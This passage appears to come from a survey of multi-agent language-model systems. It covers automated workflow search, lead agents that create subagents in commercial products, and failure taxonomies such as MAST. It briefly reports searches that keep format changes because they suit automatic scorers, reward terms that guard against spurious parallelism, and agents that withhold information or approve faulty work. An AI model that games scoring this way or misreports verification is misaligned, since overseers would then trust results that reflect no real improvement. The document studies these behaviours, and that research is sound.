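The 2025 paper on OWL reports results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Training a planner with 32 billion parameters raised the score by 16.37 points, to 52.73%. With commercial models and no such training, Workforce reached 69.70%, 2.34 points more than OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial research agent. Training the planner thus made a large difference, but the underlying model mattered at least as much.

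CAMEL's original design, the role-playing pair, remains in use alongside the newer Workforce. CAMEL's documentation still recommends the pair for most multi-agent conversations, while its code repository has a tutorial on building a committee of hackathon judges with Workforce.

### Writing a whole system at once

Two other projects generate complete agent systems as code. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), GPT-4 writes a new system in each round after reading an archive of earlier systems and their scores. The best system, run with GPT-3.5, scored 53.4% on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed method. Ye and colleagues trained MAS-GPT, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 11,442 pairs of questions and suitable systems, so that it can write a new system for each question in a single call, without a search. With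 Llama-3-70B running the systems, MAS-GPT averaged 65.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for self-consistency. With Qwen2.5-72B on five benchmarks, it led DyLAN, the next best method, by only 0.1 points.

### Once per benchmark or afresh for each task

| System | What improves with results | What happens when a new task arrives |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow and ADAS | The code and prompts of one design | The finished design runs unchanged |
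| Puppeteer | The orchestrator's choices | The orchestrator picks agents from a fixed pool, step by step |
| OWL | The planner | The planner divides the task among existing workers |
| MAS-GPT | The model that writes systems | The model writes a new system |

AFlow uses a program to search for a workflow, but by the time a user asks a question, that workflow is as fixed as MetaGPT's procedure. AFlow calls a powerful model to design the workflow during the search and then reuses the result, so Ye and colleagues' description of AFlow as making ten such calls "per query" is misleading.

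Generating a new workflow for each question doesn't seem to help much on ordinary benchmarks. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AFlow's best workflow with ScoreFlow, which generates one for each question. ScoreFlow scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher on reading comprehension and two sets of mathematics problems, and slightly lower on HumanEval.

They also found that at least one of AFlow's top five workflows solved 87.0% of the MATH problems, while ScoreFlow solved 84.4%. This comparison favours the five workflows, because a user would still have to know which of their answers was right. Running the single best workflow five times gave a similar 83.4%, so some of the apparent benefit of variety comes from having more attempts.

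The questions within each of these benchmarks are similar, which favours a single design. *ST-Bench* (2026) tests generated systems on a more varied set of 100 scientific tasks in 16 categories. Researchers optimise a system either for each task or for a whole category, and the benchmark tests both kinds of system on the same 492 new questions.

### Overfitting and unreliable scores

AFlow runs its final test on problems not used in the search, which guards against a workflow that fits only particular answers. On the mathematics problems, the final score was 56.2%, close to the 55.1% in the search described above, so there is little sign of overfitting within that benchmark.

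A workflow optimised on one subject can do poorly on another. Ye and colleagues took a workflow that AFlow had optimised on MATH and tested it on general-knowledge and programming questions, where it did worse than a single model. Designs that ADAS found by searching on mathematics problems transferred better, scoring between 70.4 and 71.9 on reading comprehension. That was above the best hand-designed method's 65.8 but well below the 79.4 of a design made for that task.

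A search keeps any change that raises the score, even if the answers are no more accurate. AFlow's search produced a mathematics workflow that puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and a workflow for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, that ends by cutting the answer down to a name or short phrase. Both changes suit the automatic scoring and may be useful, but they don't improve the reasoning. *ST-Bench* tries to prevent a worse version of this problem with a grader that rewards real numerical computation rather than safe default outputs.

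Even a fair score may be too imprecise to rank good designs. Wang and colleagues found that AFlow's top five workflows performed almost identically, although the searches used between about a million and a hundred million tokens. Their alternative, SCALE, has a model predict how well a workflow will do, then checks the prediction on 1% to 3% of the validation problems. The predictions correlated with the real scores at only 0.52. Yet SCALE used up to 83% fewer tokens, and its performance fell by just 0.61% on average, probably because several of the workflows were about equally good.

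For tasks without a correct answer, AFlow suggests using a language model as the judge. This has the same weakness as AgentVerse's evaluator, and the search would favour workflows that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

In a broader test, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic systems, including AFlow, ADAS and DyLAN, with a vote among five answers from one model. The vote was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The systems brought significant gains only on very hard mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

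Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a financial task that should suit a team, because agents can extract prices and calculate profits for several investors in parallel. A fixed system written by experts generally beat the automatic ones on this task. But the task had only 16 validation problems, so one problem could move a design's score by more than six points. The search methods may have had too little information to find a good division of labour.

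### Whether learned designs keep job roles

AFlow's best workflows consist of steps such as writing code, solving the problem in another way and choosing an answer. They have no product manager or architect, although some of the people who developed AFlow had created those roles for MetaGPT. Puppeteer's agents have names such as "critique" and "refinement" instead of job titles, and OWL's workers differ mainly in their tools.

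ADAS kept more human-like roles. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, its best design for HotpotQA used a "Reading Specialist", a "Logic Specialist" and a "Generalist". ADAS averaged 67.2% over the six benchmarks, below the 72.8% for answering directly. Zhang and colleagues fault the HotpotQA design for accumulating material instead of splitting the question into simpler ones, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the role titles.

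MAS-GPT offers a more direct test of tailored roles. To prepare the training data, a model rewrote the agents' definitions to suit each question, for example by removing a biology expert from the system for a physics problem. Without this step, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on MATH, 0.6 on MMLU and 1.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Ye and colleagues also paired each question with a randomly chosen system that had solved it, instead of the system that worked best on similar questions. This lowered the MATH score by 8.4 points and the other two by about one point each. Tailoring the roles helped a little, but choosing systems consistently helped much more on mathematics.

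Generated roles can also be specialised in name only. Jwalapuram and colleagues analysed the automatic systems' designs and found that many roles did the same job and that many of the systems amounted to little more than a vote among repeated answers. Researchers still generate roles, as in *OOPMAS* (2026), where every question gets its own set of agents, each with a prompt that specifies its role and expertise.

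*Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach by keeping ChatDev's job roles and training the agents to stay in them. The method compares each agent's behaviour with all the role descriptions and penalises the agent when its behaviour resembles another agent's role more than its own. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which agents overstepped their roles fell from 46.4% to 8.4%, but task success rose only from 67.7% to 69.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, overstepping fell from 43.4% to 0.2% and success rose from 61.7% to 67.6%.

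## How lead agents create subagents in current products

In several products released since 2025, a lead agent reads the task, decides whether to delegate any of it, writes an assignment for each subagent and combines what they return. It can create new subagents, whereas Puppeteer's orchestrator and OWL's planner can only call on existing agents. Unlike AutoAgents' Planner, the lead agent can also add agents after the work has begun.

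*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models perform as lead agents, lists four things the lead agent specifies for each subagent: a role description, a model, a set of tools and a local context, which is the text the subagent starts with. The role description doesn't have to include a job title.

### An assignment and a job title

Suppose a user asks how the chip shortage of 2021 affected carmakers and whether it could happen again. A designer who defines agents by job title might create an "automotive analyst" and an "economist" and give both the question. Those titles don't prevent the two agents from running the same searches.

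Anthropic recommends that the lead agent give each subagent an objective, clear boundaries, guidance on tools and sources, and an output format. For the chip question, two such assignments might look like this:

| Part | One subagent | The other subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find how many vehicles the five largest carmakers failed to build | Find how carmakers have changed the way they buy chips |
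| Boundaries | 2021 and 2022 only; leave out later supply | 2023 onwards; leave out lost production |
| Tools and sources | Web search, starting with annual reports | Web search, starting with company announcements |
| Output format | A table with a source for each figure | A dated list of changes, with sources |

Both subagents could have the title "automotive analyst", or no title, and the work would still be divided, because in the first section's terms an assignment specifies responsibility and access, and a title mainly supplies an identity.

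Anthropic's lead agent at first gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

### Anthropic's research system

The lead agent in Anthropic's system plans its approach and typically starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent can make three or more tool calls in parallel, then assesses the results, looks for gaps and refines its next search. Running both subagents and tool calls in parallel cuts the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

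In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent waits for the whole group of subagents to finish before it continues. This keeps coordination simple, but the lead agent can't redirect a subagent while it is working, the subagents can't share discoveries, and one slow search can delay the whole process.

A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The figure is presumably relative, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits a team unusually well because subagents can search for each company's board independently.

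The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

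Anthropic's engineers conclude that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. With several context windows, they can use more than a single agent could. Anthropic reports no run in which the single agent was allowed as many tokens as the team, so the 90.2% figure doesn't show whether dividing the work adds anything beyond the extra tokens.

Early versions of the system wasted much of this budget. Some created 50 subagents for a simple question, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist or distracted one another with constant updates. The engineers watched simulated runs step by step and mostly changed the prompts:

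| Early failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Too much effort on simple questions | One agent and 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact; 2–4 subagents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison; more than 10 subagents only for complex research |
| Duplicated searches and gaps between subagents | The four-part assignment |
| Long, specific searches that returned little | Start with short, broad searches, then narrow them |
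| A preference for websites written to rank highly in search engines | Guidance on judging the quality of sources |
| Use of the wrong tool | Examine all the tools first and prefer specialised ones |

Anthropic does not publish counts of these failures before and after the changes, but it does give a figure for a related change. An agent tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

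The lead agent generates the assignments, but it follows human-written rules on how many subagents to create for each question. Even with those rules, small changes to the lead agent's prompt could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

### How Moonshot trained a model to delegate

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator creates subagents that work in parallel. Training changes only the orchestrator, while the subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model.

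Moonshot kept the subagents fixed because it is hard to judge each agent's contribution from the final result. A team can succeed despite one subagent's poor work or fail even when most did well. With the subagents fixed, training only has to improve decisions about when to delegate and how to divide the task.

Two bad habits can develop during this training. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator falls back on working as a single agent. If the reward simply favours parallel work, the opposite can happen, and the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism". The reward combines three terms:

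r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(perf)

Here r(parallel) rewards creating subagents, which counters serial collapse, and r(finish) rewards the share of subtasks they complete, which counters spurious parallelism. The third term, r(perf), rewards the quality of the final result. An orchestrator could still score well on the first two terms by handing out trivial subtasks, but Moonshot gradually reduces their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so only the final result counts by the end of training.

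Moonshot also limits the length of a run in "critical steps", which approximate the time that a user would wait. If the run has stages t = 1 to T, then

critical steps = the sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which need 12, 10 and 8 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The agents take 32 steps in total, but the number of critical steps is (1 + 12) + 1 = 14. Twenty extra subagents with trivial tasks would leave the count at 14, so creating them brings no benefit. An uneven split of the same work into 26, 2 and 2 steps would raise the count to 28.

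The training tasks included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. A single agent could hardly finish them within the limit. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but its accuracy and its use of parallel subagents both rose during training.

| Test | Single K2.5 agent | K2.5 agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
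| WideSearch, which requires collecting many items | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of very large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp shrinks to 3.5 points against a better baseline, a single K2.5 agent that discarded its accumulated history when it ran short of context space and scored 74.9%. Most of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore come from keeping each context short, a benefit that Moonshot also emphasises. The main results don't include a comparison with an untrained orchestrator, so they don't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

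The speed results are stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score. Critical steps leave out most of the parallel work, so a faster run can still cost more. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. The page also lists much lower BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, without naming the model version or settings.

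K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents, and K2.6, released in April 2026, up to 300. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found that K2.5 was the only industrial system in its collection whose developer had publicly described training the orchestrator this way.

### Who defines the subagents

By late 2026, most of these products combined roles that people write in advance with assignments that a model writes during the task.

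| Product | What people define in advance | What the model decides during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Built-in subagents and any that the user adds | Whether to delegate, to which subagent, and the assignment |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Built-in agents and any that the user adds | The instructions for each subagent; in some settings, whether to delegate |
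| Multi-agent mode in OpenAI's programming interface | The task and the settings | How to divide the task among subagents |
| Moonshot's agent swarm | The task | The number of subagents, their roles and their assignments |

In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent is a text file with a name, a description of when to use it, and a system prompt. It can also specify a model and a list of permitted tools. The prompt for the example code reviewer in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* opens with "You are a senior code reviewer", then requires the subagent to start with the latest changes, work through a checklist and sort its findings by urgency. The reviewer has no editing tools, but the example debugger does because it has to fix what it finds.

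Claude reads the descriptions of the available subagents, chooses one and writes it a message about the task. A user can therefore define a role months before Claude writes the assignment. Claude Code also has built-in subagents, including "Explore", which can search code but not change it, and a general-purpose one for everything else.

Codex similarly has three built-in agents, which OpenAI's setup guide, *Subagents*, lists as "default", "worker" and "explorer". Willison, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found the difference between "worker" and "default" unclear. Users can also give their agents nicknames such as Atlas or Echo, which are only for display. Codex identifies each agent by a separate name and takes the agent's behaviour from its instructions, so the nickname has no effect on the role.

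The products differ more in who decides to delegate. Claude Code can delegate without a request from the user. In May 2026, Codex created subagents only when the user asked for them. By September, OpenAI had added a setting called Ultra, which lets the model delegate suitable work without being asked. The other settings still required a request. OpenAI also offers developers a test version of multi-agent mode that works with GPT-6.2 Astra and lets a "root agent" create and coordinate subagents. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had experimental subagents in March 2026, according to Willison.

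Developers also set hard limits on delegation. By default, Claude Code stops creating subagents when 20 are running and allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation. Codex's limits in May were six open agents and one layer. OpenAI warned that allowing more layers could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. Anthropic had a similar problem when a simple question led to 50 subagents.

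Moonshot advertises its swarm as having no predefined roles, but the swarm still assigns job titles when the user wants different points of view. To review a product launch, it created a senior product manager concerned about technical debt, a sceptical investor who questioned the finances and a head of customer success. Each title came with a different concern, so the titles also helped to divide the work.

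### The argument for a single shared context

Yan (2025) advised developers against the whole approach in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published the day before Anthropic's account. Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bases his argument on a hypothetical attempt to copy *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird.

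A subagent that sees only its own subtask may misunderstand it. In Walden Yan's essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a lead agent divides the work of building a *Flappy Bird* clone between two subagents. One might make a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and the other might make a bird that moves nothing like the original. Copying the user's request to both subagents may not be enough, because the lead agent has often learned important details from earlier messages and tool calls. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full history with them.

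Even then, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. The bird and the background might each be acceptable but clash in style. Yan argues more generally that actions contain unstated decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. The simplest solution is a single agent that does everything in sequence. For very long tasks, another model can condense the history into its main events and decisions.

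The essay gives reasons and an example, but no measurements. Yan repeated the argument in September 2025 in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, which compares passing context between agents to a game of telephone.

Yan and Anthropic disagree less than their advice implies, because they have different tasks in mind. Anthropic's system answers broad questions that divide into separate searches, and its subagents mainly read. Yan is thinking of programs, whose parts have to fit together. In 2025 Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents, because it offers fewer tasks that can run in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of how Claude Code used subagents at the time, usually to answer a question rather than to write code. The subagent's searches stayed out of the main agent's history, which left the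 main agent more room in its context window.

### What changed by 2026

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was using several agents successfully, as long as only one wrote code. The others reviewed or advised. Yan still considered free negotiation among many agents "mostly a distraction".

One of Cognition's results qualifies the earlier advice to share everything. A separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs, about 58% of them severe, in each set of changes Devin submits. The review works best when the reviewer has not seen the coder's history. Yan suggests two reasons. The reviewer has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can question choices the coder accepted from the user. It also has a much shorter context, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows. Suzgun and Kalai made a similar case for "fresh eyes" in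 2024.

The coder still needs the full history when it receives the review, because it has to reject suggestions that go against the user's wishes. Yan gives no figure for a reviewer that shares the coder's history or a coder that rereads its own work, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

In another arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Sending the stronger model the full history worked better than sending a selection. But Cognition's smaller model, SWE-1.5, was poor at recognising when it needed help. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, since each could take the subtasks it was best at.

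Cognition also lets a managing Devin divide a large project among other Devins. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on and relied on information the other Devins had never received. Subagents did not pass on findings that affected other subagents' work. Cognition had to address each problem separately and was still working on them in April 2026. Yan lists the job title "you're a senior software engineer" among the gimmicks of prompt writing.

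Other developers make a similar distinction between reading and writing. OpenAI's guide *Subagents* recommends starting with parallel agents for exploration, testing and summaries, and being more careful when several agents edit code at once. Claude Code now offers a "fork", which inherits the entire conversation, whereas an ordinary subagent starts afresh with the lead agent's message. A fork largely meets Yan's demand for a shared history, but two forks that run in parallel still can't see each other's new decisions. Claude Code can also give a subagent its own copy of the code, which prevents agents from overwriting each other's files but not from making incompatible choices.

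Moonshot goes further than the others by having subagents write in parallel. In one of its examples, subagents wrote different sections of a 100-page literature review based on 40 papers. If Yan is right, such a document would contain repeated explanations and inconsistent terms. Moonshot's own test includes writing texts of more than 100,000 words, but the published score combines this with searching, downloading and reading, so it doesn't show how well the swarm handles long-form writing, where the two sides disagree most.

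## What recorded runs show about how these teams fail

Anthropic and Cognition found duplicated searches and lost messages by reading their own systems' runs, but published few counts. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted the failures in runs of seven existing frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Several later studies use their list of failure types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

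### How experts built the taxonomy

A trace is the log of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Experts read them without a preset list of failures, noted what went wrong and grouped similar observations. Three of the experts then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions before the next round.

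Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching decisions and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 94% of decisions and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.88. The annotators had helped to write the definitions, so newcomers might agree less.

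The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some examples, then had it label more than 1,600 traces. On traces that experts had labelled, the model matched 94% of their decisions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77, because most failures are absent from most runs and two labellers would often agree by chance. The model missed about 23% of the failures that the experts had marked.

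### The 14 failure modes

The percentages below are shares of all labelled failures. A run with three failures counts three times, so the percentages don't measure how likely a run is to contain a particular failure.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks one of the user's requirements | 11.8% |
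| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent behaves as if it had another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent continues from an outdated state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
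| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when an instruction is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something a colleague needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent receives advice and disregards it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons its way to one step and takes another | 13.2% |
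| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The team stops before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves faulty work | 9.1% |

In an earlier version of the study, which used fewer traces, the shares of the three groups were 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes these figures. The order of the groups is the same in both versions, but the shares differ by a few percentage points, which suggests that the exact figures depend on which systems and tasks the researchers include.

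In one ChatDev run, the user asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", but the agents wrote one that takes pairs of coordinates instead.

A MetaGPT run in the same data shows how failures combine. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, describe it as follows:

1. The team's task is to build a command-line tool for transferring files.
2. The reviewer asks for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files.
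3. The tester instead adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers.
4. The next review accepts these tests as correct.

MetaGPT had delivered the reviewer's request to the tester through the shared message pool, but the tester ignored it. The reviewer then approved tests that checked nothing the user needed. Both agents stayed in role, since the tester wrote tests and the reviewer reviewed them.

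### Which failures the designs address

The failures that early designers named fit MAST fairly well, although some of the matches below are loose.

| Failure the designers had in mind | Nearest MAST mode | Remedy in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Role flipping in CAMEL | Disobeying the role specification | Rules on who instructs whom; the program stops the run |
| Endless thanks in CAMEL | Unawareness of termination conditions | An end marker and a message limit |
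| Vague instructions in ChatDev | Failure to ask for clarification | Dehallucination, in which the assistant asks for details first |
| Details lost between MetaGPT's roles | Information withholding; loss of history | Structured documents in a shared pool |
| Unfinished work in AgentVerse | Premature termination | An evaluator that sends work back |
| Code that nobody has run | No or incomplete verification | ChatDev's system test; MetaGPT's unit tests |
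| Missing or duplicate experts in AutoAgents | No direct match | Observers that review the proposed team |

The last row shows a gap in the method. An expert that the planner never created writes no messages, so its absence can show up only indirectly in the labels. For example, a team without a tester might get the label for incomplete verification.

Role flipping, the failure most closely tied to roles, makes up only 1.5% of the labels. The systems already had rules about roles when the researchers recorded the runs, and the share might be higher without them. Termination failures remain common despite similar precautions, perhaps because a message limit ends a run without helping the agents recognise that they have finished.

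None of the role designs has a specific remedy for conversation resets or for mismatches between reasoning and action, which together account for 15.4% of the labels. A mismatch arises within a single agent, so a clearer division of labour would not prevent it, though another agent might notice it. The designs deal with step repetition, the most common mode, mainly by limiting the number of rounds. A designer can add a reviewer to address incorrect verification, but the MetaGPT reviewer above was part of the problem.

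Each design also seems prone to different failures. Liu and colleagues analysed 851 of the MAST traces and found that agents in ChatDev's runs withheld information and ignored input more often than expected. MetaGPT's runs had more failures to ask for clarification, derailments, and mismatches between reasoning and action than expected. These differences are plausible, since ChatDev passes only conclusions between phases and MetaGPT gives later roles no easy way to question earlier ones. But each framework in the sample had only one communication structure, so other differences between the frameworks could explain the pattern.

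MAST also fits some newer systems less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private and argues that lost history, conversation resets and step repetition require a shared process. It adds failures that MAST lacks, such as undiscovered capabilities. Agents with separate contexts can still duplicate each other's work, however, as some of Anthropic's subagents did when they investigated the same thing.

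### Changing ChatDev's roles and structure

In some ChatDev runs, the chief product officer ended a discussion with the CEO before they had dealt with all the requirements. Cemri and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. They also told the agents that check the work to consider special cases of the task.

They also changed ChatDev's structure. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, but the new version sends the work back for revision until the CTO confirms that the team has dealt with every review comment, or until it reaches a limit.

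The researchers tested both changes with GPT-4o on 32 programs, ranging from a chess game to a body-mass calculator, and on HumanEval.

| Version of ChatDev | 32 programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Clearer roles | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% |

Successes on the 32 programs rose from 8 to 11 with clearer roles and to 13 with the new structure. A difference of three programs could easily be luck. The rewritten prompts also mix rules about authority with advice on testing, so it is unclear which helped. The new structure allows more rounds of revision and therefore more computation.

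Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 programs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such changes help, but that reliable teams need a more thorough redesign.

They made similar changes to AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, and tested them on school mathematics. With GPT-4, a prompt with a section on checking the answer raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.50%. With GPT-4o, the specialised roles again did no better than the prompt, and both raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%.

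*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an Isotopes AI system of more than 50 agents, designed around verification. An agent that writes code can't approve it. Separate critics check the work against criteria set in advance and can veto it, sending it back for another attempt. A criterion such as "test an interrupted transfer" would have given the MetaGPT reviewer a clear reason to reject the tests.

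The company evaluated the system on 522 sessions and reports that it intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them, with 38.6% overhead. Interception rates are hard to interpret because unnoticed errors are the hardest to count.

### Training agents to stay in role

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce role disobedience by training the models. They focused on ChatDev's CEO and CPO because most of the overstepping occurred while these two analysed the user's requirements.

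Their measure of role clarity compares each agent's messages with every role description, using the same cosine calculation as ChatDev's consistency score. If b(i) represents the behaviour of agent i and r(j) the description of role j, their similarity is

s(i, j) = cos(b(i), r(j)).

A softmax function turns each agent's similarities into positive shares, p(i, j), that add up to 1. Ideally an agent has a share of 1 for its own role and 0 for the others. The role clarity score is

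C = 1 / (1 + D),

where D is the square root of the sum of all squared differences from that ideal.

Suppose the CEO's messages have shares of 0.8 for the CEO role and 0.2 for the CPO role, while the CPO's have 0.3 and 0.7. The four differences are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so D = √0.26, or about 0.51, and C is about 0.66. Two agents whose messages fit both roles equally well would score 0.5. The untrained models scored 0.53 and 0.50, so if the published scores cover just these two agents, the measure barely distinguished one agent from the other.

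To obtain training data, the researchers recorded ChatDev conversations by Qwen2.5-7B and kept only those in which both agents stayed in role and used the required format. They trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate these conversations by adjusting a small set of added weights. A second term in the training objective penalised low values of p(i, i), the share for the agent's own role:

L = L(imitation) − λ × the average over all agents of log p(i, i).

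The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. The researchers also trained versions without the penalty. They ran 500 tests and counted a test as overstepping if an agent crossed a role boundary at least once in ten turns.

| Model | Training | Tests with overstepping | Role clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 46.4% | 0.533 |
| Qwen | Imitation only | 10.6% | 0.521 |
| Qwen | Imitation and role clarity | 8.4% | 0.908 |
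| Llama | None | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Llama | Imitation only | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Llama | Imitation and role clarity | 0.2% | 0.853 |

Nearly all of the reduction in overstepping came from imitating good conversations. The role clarity term raised the role clarity score, as expected from training on it, but had little further effect on the agents' behaviour. With imitation alone, Qwen overstepped far less than before even though its score fell slightly, so the score is a poor guide to overstepping.

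ChatDev's agents use a marker to announce a decision, and the overstepping rate depends on whether badly formatted markers are counted. For untrained Qwen, the rate rises from 46.4% to 67.0% when they are.

Role disobedience makes up 1.5% of all labelled failures in MAST. Both overstepping rates are much higher, but they can't be compared directly with that figure because Zhou and colleagues count tests in which small models committed any breach.

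The effect on the software was modest. "Task success" rose by 1.4 percentage points with Qwen and 5.9 with Llama. This score is an average of completeness, executability and consistency on ChatDev's own dataset, SRDD, not the share of programs that did what the user asked. On these tasks, Qwen's overstepping fell from 81.3% to 15.5%, but the share of programs that ran also fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.6%. At least for Qwen, role confusion does not seem to have been the main obstacle to good software.

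### Failures in debates between newer models

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams whose agents discuss a question instead of passing work from one to the next. The agents ran on open models from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, most of them newer than the models in the 2023 papers. The tasks covered medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge and programming.

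In most of these debates, three, five or seven agents first answered independently. They then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers. The debate ended when the agents agreed or after at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

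A language model did most of the labelling. To check it, people described the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels. A debate could have several labels:

| Category | Share of failed debates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | The group keeps a wrong interpretation after a correction |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | Agents agree before anyone has checked the answer |
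| Coordination | 53.0% | A moderator selects the wrong answer |
| Tools and evidence | 44.5% | Agents ignore the result of a search |
| Reasoning and understanding | 43.3% | An agent misreads the question |
| Communication | 14.2% | An agent contributes nothing useful |

The first figure partly results from how a recovery failure is defined. A recovery failure means that the group did not repair an error or preserve a better answer when it had the chance. Almost any discussion that lasts several rounds and ends with a wrong answer fits that definition.

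The researchers also labelled 500 successful debates and found premature consensus in 20% of them, compared with 71% of failed debates on the same datasets. Wrong interpretations persisted in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of debates in each group, so the successful teams seem to have differed mainly in correcting their mistakes. However, the labelling instructions differed between the two groups, and the researchers interpret only the large gaps.

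Larger teams were not much better at correcting themselves. A minority that began with the right answer prevailed over a majority that began with a wrong one in 7.9% of debates with three agents and 2.5% of those with seven.

Pitre and colleagues also used the same questions to compare designs that differed in only one respect. Explicit roles, such as "Skeptic" and "Verifier", had no detectable effect. Access to retrieved documents had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

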